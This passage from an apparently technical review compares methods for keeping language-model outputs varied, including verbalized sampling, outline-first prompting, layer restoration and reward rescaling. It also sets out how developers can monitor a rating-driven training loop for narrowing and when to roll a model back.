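Later tests of verbalized sampling have had less uniform results. On two creative-writing benchmarks with small Qwen and Llama models, Xu and colleagues found that it increased embedding diversity by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 and raised quality. On Qwen's stories, diversity rose from 30.2 to 42.1. Compared with verbalized sampling, their own trained models had similar diversity and higher quality.

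The stated probabilities may contribute little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request to list all the answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8% of the possible answers to a set of simple questions. Adding probabilities to the same request lowered this to 87.2%, and the method's original prompt covered 77.6%. With a small Llama model, coverage was 92.4%, 93.8% and 89.3%, in the same order. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking for several answers together, which also improved the choice sets for raters.

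A model can give more varied answers if it first plans how they will differ. In *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026) had a model write a set of short outlines that differed in features such as tone, perspective and focus, then write one answer from each. Across five kinds of task and four models, the answers were more varied than those from verbalized sampling and other prompting or sampling methods, and similar in quality.

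They also define a transmission score, the fraction of the outlines' variety that reaches the answers. If a model picks among eight equally likely outlines, the choice carries three bits of information. If a reader of the answer can tell only which half of the outlines it came from, one bit has reached the answer and the score is one-third. A low score would mean that the model had made little use of the outlines, so more varied outlines might make little difference. The same model proposes the outlines, however, so they can leave out perspectives that it rarely produces.

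A request for variety can fail once a memory system has added the user's preferences, as it did in the MemBubble experiments. Prompting also doesn't repair the model itself. Karouzos and colleagues turned off the reasoning that Olmo 3 normally writes before its answers, which reduced accuracy without restoring variety. They conclude that the loss of variety is in the weights, and suggest training on example answers from more sources. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) instead restores some of a tuned model's layers to their pretrained state. On open-ended questions, this added variety even when the model was already using verbalized sampling, and most answers remained correct.

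### Wording, substance and blind spots

A method can do well on a diversity measure without giving users more ideas, so it matters what each experiment counted.

| Method | Evidence about substance |
|---|---|
| Writing the choice set together | More of the values that people hold appeared |
| Choosing examples by coverage | More distinct maths solutions in a small human check |
| Inverse probability scaling | Many more valid solutions to puzzles |
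| Verbalized sampling | Greater embedding diversity, but little or no gain over a plain list |
| Outlines first | More varied answers according to a judge model |
| Soft preference learning | More varied viewpoints, with less change in content |
| Reward rescaling | Mostly wording in open-ended answers |
| DivPO | More names, cities and jobs, but only wording in stories |

Maximal marginal relevance and quality-diversity archives can preserve either, depending on how the developer defines similarity or draws the cells.

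None of these methods can correct an error that raters tend to miss if it relies only on those raters' judgements. Suppose 55% of raters prefer a confident answer with a factual error to a correct one, and the model starts out giving each equally often. With ordinary RLHF and a β of 0.1, the model would give the wrong answer 88% of the time. It would do so 55% of the time with soft preference learning and an α of 1, and 50% of the time with reward rescaling if both answers passed the threshold. The last two methods make the error less common than ordinary RLHF does only because they preserve more variety.

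To remove a wrong answer that raters scored highly, a developer needs evidence from another source, such as a reference work, a program that runs the code or an expert with time to check. If that evidence puts the answer below the quality threshold, the developer can exclude it and still protect the variety among correct answers. Outside evidence is also needed to identify merits that raters overlook. A diversity method may keep quiet stories in circulation, but it can't show that careful readers would prefer them.

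### Monitoring the loop

A developer who wants to catch narrowing early needs a fixed set of prompts and a record of how the system answered them before the loop began. The set should mix open-ended requests with factual ones. Two hundred open-ended prompts with 20 answers each would be a reasonable start. If the effective number of kinds has a standard deviation of 1.5 across prompts, the average over 200 prompts has a standard error of about 0.1. The developer should keep some prompts out of all training and tuning, so that the system can't improve on the test prompts without improving elsewhere.

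Each check should compare the system with its original version as well as with the previous release. A 2% loss of variety in one release may not look alarming, but if every release loses that much, about a third of the original variety is gone after 20 releases. For an assistant with a memory bank, each prompt should also run with the memory switched off. If only the answers with memory have narrowed, the likely cause is the bank or the way the system searches it. If both sets have narrowed since the loop began, the model itself has probably changed.

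Developers should chart variety and quality together, because a system that makes fewer mistakes can look as if it has narrowed. People or tests independent of the ratings should first mark which answers are acceptable, and developers can then count the different kinds of acceptable answer. If some of those kinds disappear while users' ratings rise, the ratings may be removing answers that some users need.

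The developer should write the rollback rule before seeing the results. One possible rule is to return to the last sound version if the number of acceptable kinds of output is more than 10% below its original level in two checks in a row. The exception is when independent judges find a gain in quality that the developer had agreed in advance would justify the loss. The developer should also roll back after a clear fall in independently judged quality alone, even if ratings have gone up. Requiring two checks for variety reduces false alarms but lets a real problem run for longer, so a system that updates every few hours needs frequent checks.

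To roll back the system, the developer needs saved copies of the weights, the memory bank and the rules for using ratings. The developer also has to set aside the ratings and outputs collected since the fault began, or correct them to account for which outputs users saw. Otherwise the next training run could narrow the restored model's outputs again.
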